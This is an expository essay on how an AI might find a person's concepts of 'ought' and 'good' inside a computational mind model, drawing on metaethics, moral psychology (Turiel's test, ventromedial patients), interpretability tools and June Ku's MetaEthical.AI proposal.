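# Locating moral concepts inside a computational model of a person's mind

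## What is being looked for, and in what

A value specification is a formal statement of what an AI should pursue. Its designers can list the values directly, or they can have the AI examine a computational model of a person's mind, find what the person means by "ought" or "good", and use that meaning to work out what to pursue. The second approach spares the designers from writing down values that nobody can fully state, but they must still specify which of the mind's many states is the concept. Nobody has carried out the whole search on a person, because no model of a human brain is detailed enough. Researchers have carried out parts of it on language models, the neural networks that generate text, and much of the evidence comes from that work.

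When a woman thinks "I ought to visit my father", four things may be happening in her mind: she recognises a moral word, predicts that her sister would approve of the visit, feels a wish to go, and judges that going is required of her. Each involves a representation, which is an internal state or pattern that carries information the rest of her mind can use. Each representation is therefore a candidate for the state that plays the role of "ought", but a value specification needs the one involved in the judgment.

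An AI that mistook a person's recognition of the word "ought" for her concept of ought would have no basis for ranking actions. The state that recognises the word is active whether she thinks "I ought to visit my father" or "I am wrong to say I ought to visit my father", so it favours neither going nor staying. At worst, the AI would try to keep that state active by constantly exposing her to sentences that contain "ought".

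Predicted approval at least ranks actions, though in the wrong order. The AI would arrange the visit that the sister will hear about. If the family had fallen out with the old man, the AI would keep the woman at home regardless of her own judgment. It could also change the sister's opinion instead of arranging visits, which would be easier.

The wish is harder to dismiss. An AI that pursued it would take her to her father only on the days when she felt like going, and people mostly tell themselves "I ought to" on the other days. Wish and judgment can even separate permanently. Schroeter and Schroeter note in *Metasemantics and Metaethics*, a survey of how moral words get their content, that a person can become cynical and still be competent with the meaning of moral terms. Some philosophers hold, however, that a moral judgment expresses a desire or an emotion rather than a belief, which makes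 the judgment itself a kind of wish. The distinction is then between a passing inclination and a more settled attitude, perhaps a higher-order preference, which is a preference about what to value or how to decide. A searcher can try to tell the inclination from the judgment without settling that dispute.

On most Sundays all four occur together, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching her. The informative case is a Sunday when nobody would know about the visit and she does not feel like going, but she still judges that she must.

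### Word, concept and property

The word "ought" is a string of letters or sounds, the concept is what a speaker grasps in using it, and the property is whatever makes an act one that ought to be done, if anything does. Schroeter and Schroeter use the example of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus. Someone can understand both names and still be surprised to learn that they refer to the same planet, because they grasp it in two different ways. People can also use a concept competently without knowing the nature of what it refers to, as they did with "water" long before anyone knew that water was H₂O.

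A specification that refers to the woman's concept allows for her being mistaken about what she ought to do. The AI is supposed to work out what the concept picks out instead of treating her present opinions as final. The designers would need a complete ethical theory to specify the property directly. They could specify the word with only a dictionary, but the AI would then learn nothing about what to do.

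Philosophers disagree about how much of what fixes a word's reference lies in the speaker's head. Internalists hold that the speaker's own criteria for using a word, sometimes together with facts about her environment, settle what it refers to. Externalists add other factors, such as the word's causal history or the speaker's links to other people who use it. Some externalists accept that a perfect duplicate of a person, on a duplicate planet with no connection to ours, would not mean by "right" what the original means. If they are correct, even a perfect copy of the woman's brain omits something that fixes the reference of her "ought", and the searcher also needs a record of her past and her community.

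Neural network researchers use "concept" in a less demanding sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for analysing the internal workings of AI models, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. Both "a moral word is present" and "this act is required" meet that definition, so a searcher has to look at what each state does to tell them apart.

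### Functional role

The functional role of a state consists of what typically causes it, what it combines with in reasoning, and what it brings about. A standard example is pain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's deliberately simple account, bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to make a person anxious, convinced that the body has been harmed, and eager for the feeling to stop. This description doesn't mention nerves, and functionalism is the view that any state with this role is pain, whatever it is made of. The search requires only the weaker assumption that a state's role is good evidence of which state it is.

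Philosophers have treated moral words the same way. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whose view Schroeter and Schroeter discuss, take competence with "fair" to consist in a pattern of dispositions to draw certain inferences, recognise certain cases and feel certain motives. A role of this kind casts doubt on word recognition as a way to locate the woman's "ought", because she could make the same judgment by thinking "he is alone and it is my turn", without any moral word.

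### Three kinds of mind model

A mind model is any computational model of a person's mind. The most demanding kind is a brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve that term for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. With an emulation of the woman, a searcher could record every modelled neuron while she thought about her father, silence any of them, restore the starting state and run the same Sunday again. But the searcher would see only unlabelled voltages and connections, and would still have to find out which of them amount to a belief. No one has such a model of a human being. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small organisms such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human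 cortex that scientists had imaged at single-synapse resolution measured about one cubic millimetre.

A decision algorithm describes a mind in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing, and June Ku has proposed a procedure for extracting one from a causal model of a brain. With this algorithm, the searcher could read off how confident the woman is that her father is lonely, delete that belief, and compute what she would then choose. The searcher could also read off her higher-order preferences. But if the extraction recorded a habit as a preference, or left out a mood that matters, tests on the algorithm alone might never reveal the mistake.

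The third option is to train a model on the person's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on an individual's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but they call it a simulation because it matches outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Max Schons, who led that project, draws the same contrast in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, where he says that emulation replicates the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour, while language models are brain simulators only "in a sense". A searcher can easily observe and alter every number in a diary model. But its training rewards predicting what the woman would write, so a state in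 it that looks like her "ought" may be a forecast of her words, with no counterpart in her own deliberation.

General-purpose language models are a step further from any one person's mind because they are trained on text from a great many people. A moral concept in one of them therefore belongs to nobody in particular. Experiments on them provide evidence about search methods, but only indirect evidence about any person.

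### The tools

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, which make up its internal activity. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space of many dimensions. For an emulation, the lists could contain firing rates instead.

A direction is a vector in that space, and researchers often take one to stand for a single property. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the classic example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Not every concept works this way, and Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

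A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from the activity, such as whether a sentence concerns a duty. A linear probe multiplies the activity h by learned weights W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property, such as the word "ought". As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and measuring how much more accurate the real one is.

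A feature is a unit in a learned description of the activity. Features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of numbers, h, from a few of them: h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and nearly all the entries of z are zero. The network needs no labelled examples, so it can find distinctions nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to work out what each dictionary entry responds to. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for structures that also have a causal effect on behaviour connected with the concept, but the word is commonly used for any entry in the dictionary.

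The researcher uses the remaining tools to intervene in the model's computation. Patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. For example, the researcher can run the model on "I ought to visit my father, so on Sunday I will" and on "I used to visit my father, so on Sunday I will", copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the predicted continuation shifts towards visiting. Steering adds a direction v to the activity h at a chosen strength α, giving h + αv. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activity on two contrasting sets of texts. Removal deletes a component or direction, or replaces it with its average. Deleting a direction w from h leaves h − (h·w / w·w)w, which is h without the part that lies along w. If the activity were only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction were (1, 0), steering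 at strength 2 would give (5, 4) and removal would give (0, 4).

Intervening on a model gives better evidence than reading its internal states, but it can also mislead. Removing a feature may leave the model's behavior unchanged because another pathway carries the same information, and steering may succeed through side effects on other features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, sets the sensible standard that a feature is scientifically useful only when causal validation accompanies its interpretation.

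### Where a person differs from a network

The search in a person starts from the same position as the search in a network. The searcher faces a large system of unlabelled states, suspects that one of them plays a certain role, and has to change it to confirm this. Neither search is guaranteed to find a single location. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which turns a language model's refusals on or off may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and a person's concept of "ought" could also be spread over several locations.

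The brain receives hormones and other chemical signals from the body as well as sights and sounds, and Zanichelli and colleagues say an embodied emulation has to handle both. If dread or tiredness shapes the woman's judgment about her father, a model of her neurons alone may get the judgment wrong. On externalist views, part of what she means by the word also depends on her history with her father and with the people she learned it from.

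Researchers can delete a direction from a language model to see what happens, but they must not remove a living woman's affection for her father to see whether her sense of duty survives. She can also reject the result, or change her mind on hearing it. It is hard to decide how much her rejection should count, because she may be unable to tell by introspection what she means by "ought".

### The origin of the idea

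Luke Muehlhauser's *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011) proposes decoding the cognitive algorithms behind a person's use of moral words. The post is part of a series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. It begins with the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls with nobody to hear it makes a sound. The tree does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in a brain, and once the meaning is settled there is nothing left to argue about. An "austere" metaethicist treats "right" the same way, asking what a person means by it and then telling them what is right. Alex, the questioner in the post, isn't sure what she means, so the austere metaethicist can't help her further. An "empathic" metaethicist offers to help decode the cognitive algorithms that produced her question, and then to answer it.

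Muehlhauser grants that nobody would take such trouble over the word "sound", but he thinks moral terms deserve it because they are about what we want, and we often do not know what we want. He suspects that no definition a person stipulates for "ought" matches what that person means by it. He observes that some people use "stealing is wrong" to vent a feeling, others to give a command and others to state a fact, which is a reason to carry out the search person by person. The post gives no procedure for this search, and Muehlhauser says there is no completed cognitive neuroscience to draw on.

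Suppose scientists had a full trace of the brain events that led Alex to ask her question. Someone would still have to identify which of those events constitute her "ought". If that person chose them by personal moral conviction, they would give the AI their own ethics instead of Alex's.

Before seeing any candidates, the searcher fixes a description of the role that "ought" plays, in terms of causes and effects. The searcher then extracts a decision algorithm from the mind model, to have beliefs and preferences to examine as well as raw activity. Next, the searcher looks for representations that might fill the role, and tests whether each one responds to more than moral words and whether the person's judgments and choices depend on it. The searcher chooses last, and may by then have several candidates left, or none.

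## Describing what "ought" and "good" do before searching

The role description comes before the search because a searcher who had already seen candidates would be tempted to fit the description to them. If one candidate were a state that is active whenever the woman thinks about her family, for example, the searcher might easily decide that "ought" mostly concerns family. The evidence for what belongs in the description comes from people, not from brain models or language models. The description has to cover what prompts the judgment, what she may infer from it, what it leads to, and how it can correct her own desires.

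A person may judge that she ought to visit her father because he is alone, because she promised, or because it is her turn. She may also accept this judgment on a friend's word. Other people reach such judgments from different considerations, so the description of what "ought" does should refer to considerations that favour an action without specifying which ones.

Once she accepts the judgment, she can no longer hold that staying at home is just as acceptable. If the only train leaves at nine, she will conclude that she ought to catch it. She will also grant that her brother ought to go if his situation is the same as hers. The philosopher R. M. Hare made this last inference a condition on moral rules, which he said had to be "universalizable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he meant that they contain no names or definite descriptions.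 A rule that exempts her brother merely because he is Tom fails this condition.

She can also think "If I ought to visit him, I ought to cancel lunch" without judging that she ought to visit him. Such sentences are a problem for philosophers who think moral words express attitudes, since a person who says this one expresses no attitude towards going. Schroeter and Schroeter discuss this difficulty, known as the Frege-Geach problem, and the searcher faces a practical version of it. The woman uses the concept when she supposes, doubts or denies something as well as when she judges, but guilt and intention follow only from judging. A searcher whose description ignored this difference would reject the right state because it didn't produce guilt every time she wondered about something.

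A person who accepts that she ought to go tends to intend to go, feel guilty if she stays at home without an excuse, blame a brother who skips his turn, and advise a friend in the same position. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) describes a model in which people who have acquired a norm are characteristically motivated to comply with it and to punish violators. The philosopher Allan Gibbard goes further and defines an act as wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who does it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. A role description needs only the weaker claim that guilt and resentment tend to occur.

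The judgment can also oppose what she wants. When she judges that she ought to go but does not feel like it, she treats her reluctance as something to get over. She may even wish she felt differently, which is a higher-order preference. A strong craving can also oppose what she wants, but craving a cigarette does not lead her to regard her wish to be healthy as a mistake.

### Two sample descriptions

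Philosophers have a standard way of defining a term by its role, which David Lewis worked out in general form. They replace the term with a variable, write down everything the role involves, and then claim that something fills the role. Here, the claim is that the woman's mind contains a type of state X that behaves as described in the middle column below, and a type of state Y that behaves as described in the right-hand column. Each entry describes a tendency, which a later stage of the search can turn into a numerical penalty for candidates that violate it.

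| Part of the role | "Ought": X concerns a person, an action and a situation | "Good": Y concerns a thing and what she compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | She takes something about the situation to favour the action strongly enough to settle what that person is to do. | She compares the thing with others of its sort, or with a standard she accepts. |
| What she may infer | The person may not simply leave the action undone. The same holds for anyone in the same situation, and for any step the action needs. | Anything just like it is good too, and something else may be better. Nothing follows yet about what anyone must do. |
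| What it leads to | For herself, an intention, and guilt if she fails without excuse. For others, advice beforehand and blame afterwards. | Choosing it, recommending it, praising it, being glad of it. |
| How it corrects desire | It can persist when she does not want to act and nobody would know. She then treats her reluctance as something to overcome. | She can judge a thing good while disliking it, and try to acquire a taste for it. |

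The middle column mentions guilt and blame, and someone could object that explaining those already requires using "wrong". Lewis's method allows for this because it can define several terms together. Guilt would get its own variable and role, as a painful feeling about one's own act that moves a person to confess, apologise or make amends.

The difference between the two columns shows up in ordinary cases. It would be good if the woman's father were twenty years younger, but nobody ought to make him so. It would be good to bring his neighbour some flowers, but she need not feel guilty if she doesn't. "Good" also comes in degrees, whereas the visit either is or is not something she ought to make. An AI that mistook her "good" for her "ought" would treat every missed improvement as a failure of duty. If it made the opposite mistake, it could identify the acts she thinks necessary but could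 not rank the many she thinks merely permissible.

### The same role with different applications

Neither description lists the things that are good or the acts that people ought to do. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) gives the classic reason for leaving them out. Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a book that gives their word for "good". The book is right, since the islanders use the word as their most general term for commending. But they apply it to bold, burly men who have collected more scalps than most, while the missionary applies it to meek people who collect none. They still understand each other. The islanders can tell that the missionary is commending the meek, and they find it odd.

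Hare separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria by which people apply it. If "good" worked like "red", the missionary would have to conclude that the book had mistranslated the word. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* connects this distinction with Hare's lifelong concern that different cultures, and generations within a culture, should be able to discuss morals with each other. The missionary example shows that a word's role can stay the same while its extension, the set of things it applies to, changes completely. A searcher who looked for the state that is active in response to gentleness would find the missionary's "good" but not the islanders'.

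Hare had proposed that a man's moral principles are the universal principles he acts on. Philippa Foot replied that defining moral principles by this role alone counts too many principles as moral. As Mary Midgley recounts in *Is moral a dirty word*, Foot gave the counterexample of a man who never steps on the lines between paving stones and wants everyone else to avoid them too. His rule is not a moral one, however faithfully he keeps it. She thought that moral principles must concern human good and harm, and must be serious. Her objection has more force against a description of the moral "ought" than against one of "good", because people call knives and holidays good without thinking of morality. It suggests that a searcher should at least be suspicious of a candidate that responds only to trivial matters, such as where people step on a pavement.

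Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar case in the early 1990s against a theory of what moral words refer to. They based it on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ rather than H₂O. Most philosophers agree that "water" refers to XYZ there and to H₂O here. If a visitor from Earth pointed at a river there and denied that it was water, the visitor and the locals would not be disagreeing, because they would be using "water" for different liquids.

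Horgan and Timmons argued against the version of moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, that explains reference by causes. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post on the argument, gives an example. Perhaps "right" refers to whatever property of actions causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If that property is maximising happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness. Imagine a planet whose people use "right" much as we do, to guide action and settle what to praise, but whose practices respond to something else, such as whether an act respects certain duties. By the causal theory, their "right" refers to a different property. A visitor who called a broken promise right because it made people happier would then not contradict a local who called it wrong, just as the two would not contradict each other about water. Yet they do seem to disagree,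 so Horgan and Timmons concluded that the causal theory is false of moral words.

If that is correct, a searcher should not identify the woman's "ought" by finding the property in the world that her state responds to. Someone on the other planet could have the same concept and respond to a different property. Finding the concept would also not finish the AI's work, because a shared role does not determine which acts are right.

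Pekka Väyrynen observes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that many philosophers think the Moral Twin Earth objection makes any version of naturalist moral realism it applies to hopeless. Janice Dowell replies, as Schroeter and Schroeter report, that the case does not parallel Putnam's and that the intuitions it elicits have no bearing on a theory of how reference works. This reply has some force, because English speakers have some authority about how they would use their own word "water" but much less about what a word means in the language of an imaginary planet. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defended the intuitions against a different critic, Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to debunk them. Dowell's point weakens the case against causal theories without supporting any particular one, so a searcher still has reason to begin with the concept's role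 and keep its causal history as further evidence.

### Whether the judgment has to motivate

The samples list an intention among the effects of "ought". Motivational internalists think the link is stronger than a tendency. In the strong form that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* sets out, making a moral judgment necessarily involves some motivation to act on it, even if self-interest wins in the end. Externalists think that the motivation comes from a separate desire, which a person might lack. (This dispute has nothing to do with the one between internalists and externalists about reference.)

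The usual argument against internalism relies on the amoralist, someone who judges that she ought to visit her father but has no motivation to go. If such a person is possible, motivation is not part of making the judgment. Internalists reply that she is impossible, and that anyone who seems to fit the description is either insincere or using "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call obligatory. The argument tends to stall here because the two sides disagree about whether the amoralist is conceivable.

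Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational*, argued that internalists must either state their view so weakly that it loses its philosophical interest or make a substantive claim that evidence can refute. As evidence against the substantive claim, Roskies presented people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, as real amoralists. Roskies held that these patients have normal moral beliefs and make normal moral judgments but are not inclined to act on them, and called them "walking counterexamples" to internalism.

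Two kinds of data support that description. The best-known patient, EVR, kept his high intelligence after frontal lobe surgery. But Yang recounts in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient* that EVR could not hold down a job and that his marriages failed. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested such a patient in 1991 and found his social knowledge intact. Damasio and two co-workers had reported in 1990 that patients of this kind did not show the usual change in skin conductance, a measure of sweating, in response to socially charged stimuli. Roskies concluded from the intact knowledge and the missing skin response that the patients made the judgments but lacked the motivation.

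The second half of that inference is weaker, because sweating is at best an indirect sign of motivation. Yang thinks it is probably a mistake to measure motivation by sweating at all. He adds that internalism concerns sincere judgments about what one ought to do oneself, and that the experiments cannot guarantee that the patients made any. A patient could solve a set problem about a stranger's dilemma without deciding anything about his own life.

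Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied to Roskies, and in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism* they restate their conclusion that neither Roskies's evidence nor the other data they considered undermines internalism. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, lists the defences that Kennett, Fine and others have used: that the people in question lack moral concepts, that they judge only in the inverted-commas sense, or that they are motivated after all. The paper mainly answers another critic, Michael Cholbi, who granted that the patients understand moral concepts but doubted that they hold moral beliefs, suggesting that they reason only from suppositions. Roskies answers that someone who accepts only "if enslaving people is wrong, so is selling them" cannot say whether selling people is wrong. The patients can, and they give the same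 answers as everyone else.

Roskies explains the condition as the loss of the pathway that normally carries moral judgments to the systems for emotion and motivation. On this account, people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts, and early damage prevents them from doing so, but adults who have already learned the concepts keep them. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, offers internalists a different explanation, in which the patients form weaker judgments about what they ought to do. Their motivation is therefore weaker too, and their standing desires for larger and quicker rewards outweigh it.

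These accounts predict much the same behaviour, in which a patient gives the right answer and then does something else, but they disagree about the cause. Roskies thinks the state that plays the role of "ought" has normal strength but its output is cut off. Leary thinks the state itself is weak. On the inverted-commas reading, the active state is a belief about other people's opinions. Nobody can currently tell these explanations apart by questioning patients and measuring how much they sweat, but a searcher with a good enough causal model of a patient's brain could.

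Until then, the description should include motivation as a typical effect of moral judgment, not a condition for it. If it were a condition and Roskies were right, a search in EVR would find nothing, or would find some lesser state that still moved him to act. Leaving motivation out would be worse, because we could then mistake a belief about what people call obligatory for a moral judgment. The two also respond differently to other people's opinions. If EVR learned that everyone around him had stopped objecting to the sale of human beings, his use of "wrong" in the inverted-commas sense would change with their opinion, but a real judgment would not have to.

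### Which "ought"

English uses "ought" for several kinds of requirement. Suppose the woman has a fever that Sunday. She may think that morally she ought to visit her father, that for her own sake she ought to stay in bed, and that legally she ought to have filed her tax return by now. She still has to decide what she ought to do all things considered.

The effects in the sample description help separate these. If she neglects her health, she is likely to feel regret or annoyance, with no inclination to apologise to anyone. If she breaks a tax rule, she may feel guilty or only worry about the fine, and she will accept that filing late would not have been wrong if the legislature had set a later date. Guilt and blame therefore point to the moral "ought", and an intention to act points to the all-things-considered one. The mind may instead have a single "ought" that takes a standard as an additional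 input, which is how many linguists treat the English word. A searcher would then find one state in all four cases and have to look for whatever supplies the standard.

The all-things-considered "ought" is the better target for an AI that acts on one woman's behalf, because she uses it to decide what to do. An AI that served only her moral judgments would send her out even when she had a fever. But an AI that acts for many people at once may need the moral "ought", because what each person has most reason to do, all things considered, may often be to look after themselves at the others' expense. Some philosophers hold that moral principles necessarily override all others in a conflict. On that view, the two verdicts agree whenever morality requires something, so the choice of target matters little. Other philosophers reject this view, and a description of the moral "ought" that included it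 would settle the dispute by stipulation.

The searcher is looking for moral judgments, as distinct from non-moral ones such as legal or aesthetic judgments. Whether a moral judgment is correct is a separate question. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished the two senses of "moral" involved here, one opposed to "non-moral" and the other, which implies correctness, opposed to "immoral". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists sometimes lose sight of this distinction and write as if classifying a judgment as moral showed that it was true.

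### Turiel's test

Psychologists have a test meant to pick out moral judgments by their role. Elliot Turiel devised it in the 1970s to show that young children do not treat all rules alike. The experimenter describes a transgression, such as a child pushing another off a swing or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong and why. The experimenter also asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or another time. The act counts as a moral transgression for the child being tested if that child thinks it wrong regardless of authority and place, and as a conventional one if the child thinks it wrong only because of a local rule.

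Over the next decade, many studies found the pattern Turiel predicted. Children thought hitting and stealing would be wrong whatever the teacher said, usually because someone got hurt. They thought chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Most made the distinction by age four. The searcher could similarly ask the woman whether she would still think she ought to visit her father if her whole family agreed that nobody needed to any more. If she would, she is not merely tracking a family rule.

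Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that nearly all the harmful acts in these studies came from the schoolyard, even in a study of psychopathic murderers in prison. They ran an internet survey with 1,635 adults and a wider range of harms. Each participant read a short scenario, said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9, then answered again after a change in the time, the place or the rules. In six of the nine sets of scenarios, the change concerned authority.

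| Act | OK without a prohibition | OK despite a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

The differences are large, and in every row some participants let authority decide whether a harmful act was acceptable. Many also thought it had been OK for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. The gap between periods was small for slavery, which 11% of participants judged acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South. Kelly and colleagues concluded that harm does not reliably produce the pattern that Turiel's school regards as the mark of a moral judgment.

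The table also supports a milder reading. In four of the six rows, most people still thought the act wrong when nothing prohibited it. Permission can also change the act itself, since a trainee who joins a unit that openly uses rough interrogations has arguably agreed to them. The order of the two scenarios affected answers in most sets, and other researchers have disputed both the methods and the analysis.

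Critics have also pointed to acts that seem harmless but still produce the moral pattern. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, considered it a serious moral offence for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the participants did see a harm, because they believed these acts would deny the father's soul salvation. Shaun Nichols found that Americans judged it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water glass before drinking, even if the hosts allowed it, and concluded that disgust can produce the pattern without harm. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone was negatively affected, 71% of participants thought the other guests were. A harm clause is therefore hard to test, because people see harms that the experimenter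 did not.

Passing the test also differs from having the concept. Turiel took his criteria from a list that philosophers had disputed for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether they identify moral judgments at all. Research on psychopaths shows the risk of equating the test with the concept. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders, unlike ten other offenders, responded alike to moral and conventional transgressions, and several philosophers inferred that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later gave 109 offenders a modified version of the task and found that total psychopathy scores did not predict performance. A searcher can reasonably count independence from authority in a candidate's favour, but should not conclude from a failed test that a person lacks the concept "ought".

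### How much to put in

If the description of what a moral concept does is too general, it fits too many of a person's mental states. "Whatever tends to make her act" fits her desires, her habits and her fear of what her sister will say. Adding that she feels guilty when she acts against the state rules out the habits. But a woman whose parents scolded her for stepping on the lines between paving stones might still feel guilty when she does it, even if she doesn't think it is wrong.

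Each further clause in the description excludes more false candidates, but it also excludes some people. A clause about harm leaves out anyone whose morality concerns purity or respect for the dead. Nichols objected to Gibbard's definition on the grounds that children do not understand guilt until about seven, although by Turiel's test they make moral judgments at four. A clause requiring motivation leaves out the cynic and, if Roskies is right about him, EVR. Schroeter and Schroeter's general constraint is that the conditions for grasping a meaning must be rich enough to single out one content, but not so rich that different people, or one person at different ages, can no longer share it. Jackson and Pettit deal with part of the problem by treating a person's present pattern of dispositions as a starting point, and taking "fair" to refer to whatever property the person would arrive at after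 ideal reflection on all the relevant facts. That allows for ignorance and error, but two people who start from different patterns may still arrive at different properties.

An invented example shows how sharply the two risks trade off. Suppose a description has ten independent clauses, each true of 90% of people who have the concept. Only 35% of these people satisfy all ten clauses, but if the searcher requires only eight, 93% qualify. Suppose also that a mind model contains 10,000 irrelevant states, each with an even chance of satisfying any given clause. About ten of these states will satisfy all ten clauses by luck, and about 550 will satisfy at least eight. Clauses in a real description would overlap, since people prone to guilt are often also prone to blame, so ten of them would exclude fewer false candidates than in this example.

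## Extracting a decision algorithm from a brain: June Ku's proposal

A description of the role of "ought" uses terms like "judges", "intends" and "feels guilty", while an emulation of the woman's brain would contain only voltages and connections. June Ku, who has experience in programming and academic philosophy, wrote a procedure called MetaEthical.AI for getting from one to the other. Ku released it as program code and introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). (Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or thought mean what it does.) *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlined the procedure in English later that year, and *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) gave a less technical account.

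The AI first extracts a decision algorithm from a model of each person's brain. It then works out what that algorithm would value if it decided better by its own standards. The procedure uses an idealised brain model, and nobody has run it on an actual one.

### The inputs

Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world, including every adult human brain in fine physical detail. The first post opens with a short summary, "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and "friendliness" is an older term for an AI's being good for people. The assumptions let Ku ask what would count as finding someone's values without having to say how to find them with real data. One reader of the first post thought the assumptions made the approach, like AIXI, unworkable in practice, but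 that it might still serve as a model of the ideal.

The causal models are the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable has a rule that fixes its value from the variables that directly affect it, so a searcher can compute what would happen if someone set a variable by hand. Ku generates these models from causal Markov models, in which what happens next depends only on the present state. The AI can therefore examine how a brain would respond to every possible input. Even if the woman's father has never phoned her at night, the model determines what she would do if he did. Ku has said that whole brain emulations would probably work as well.

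### Matching brain states to decision states

In Ku's outline, a decision algorithm is a tuple, or fixed list, of mathematical parts. The parts describe a mind using credences (degrees of belief) and utility functions (which rank things by preference). An implementation function assigns a decision state to each brain state.

The assignment must give the same result whether the AI lets the brain run for one step and then translates its new state into a decision state, or translates first and then lets the decision algorithm run for one step. If T is the brain's rule for moving from state to state, D is the algorithm's rule and f is the implementation function, then f(T(b)) = D(f(b)) for every brain state b.

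Suppose a brain has only four states, where b1 leads to b3, b2 to b4, b3 to b1, and b4 to b2. If the algorithm has two decision states, the implementation function sorts the four brain states into two groups.

| Grouping | What happens after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {b1, b2} and {b3, b4} | b1 and b2 both move to the other group, and so do b3 and b4 | Passes |
| {b1, b4} and {b2, b3} | b1 and b4 both move to the other group, and so do b2 and b3 | Passes |
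| {b1} and {b2, b3, b4} | b2 moves to b4 and stays in its group, but b3 moves to b1 and leaves it | Fails |

The last grouping fails because knowing only that the brain is in the larger group is not enough to predict which group comes next, so no rule D can be written for it.

But two groupings pass. In each, let the group containing b1 stand for "I ought to visit my father" and the other group for "I may stay at home". Both groupings describe a woman who changes her mind at every step, and they agree about b1 and b3. However, when her brain is in b2, she judges that she ought to go according to one grouping, and that she may stay according to the other. Swapping the labels produces two more readings that pass, in which all her judgments are reversed. There are fifteen ways to sort four states into any number of groups, and seven meet the condition, including putting all four together and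 keeping them all apart. Larger systems have the same problem, and there are general proofs that many mappings fit.

### The further criteria

Ku therefore asks that the algorithm compress the brain's transition rule as well as match the brain, so that a short description replaces a long table. A brain of only twenty neurons, each on or off, has 1,048,576 states, and a full table needs a line for each. A description such as "She wants to catch the nine o'clock train and thinks the walk takes half an hour" would cover many of those lines at once.

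The algorithm should also assign probabilistically coherent beliefs, including beliefs about causes. For example, it should not make the woman 70% sure that her father is alone and 60% sure that he is not. It should be instrumentally rational, meaning that her choices should serve her ends given her beliefs. Finally, it should be ambitious, explaining as much as possible of what the brain does. Ku's first post called part of this "charity", the philosophers' term for interpreting people as reasonable where the evidence allows. Ku says the approach combines David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

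In the four-state brain, an algorithm that lumps all the states together does poorly on ambition because it explains nothing, and one that keeps them all apart does poorly on compression because it is as long as the original table. The two groupings that pass in the table above are equally short and equally informative, so neither criterion favors one over the other.

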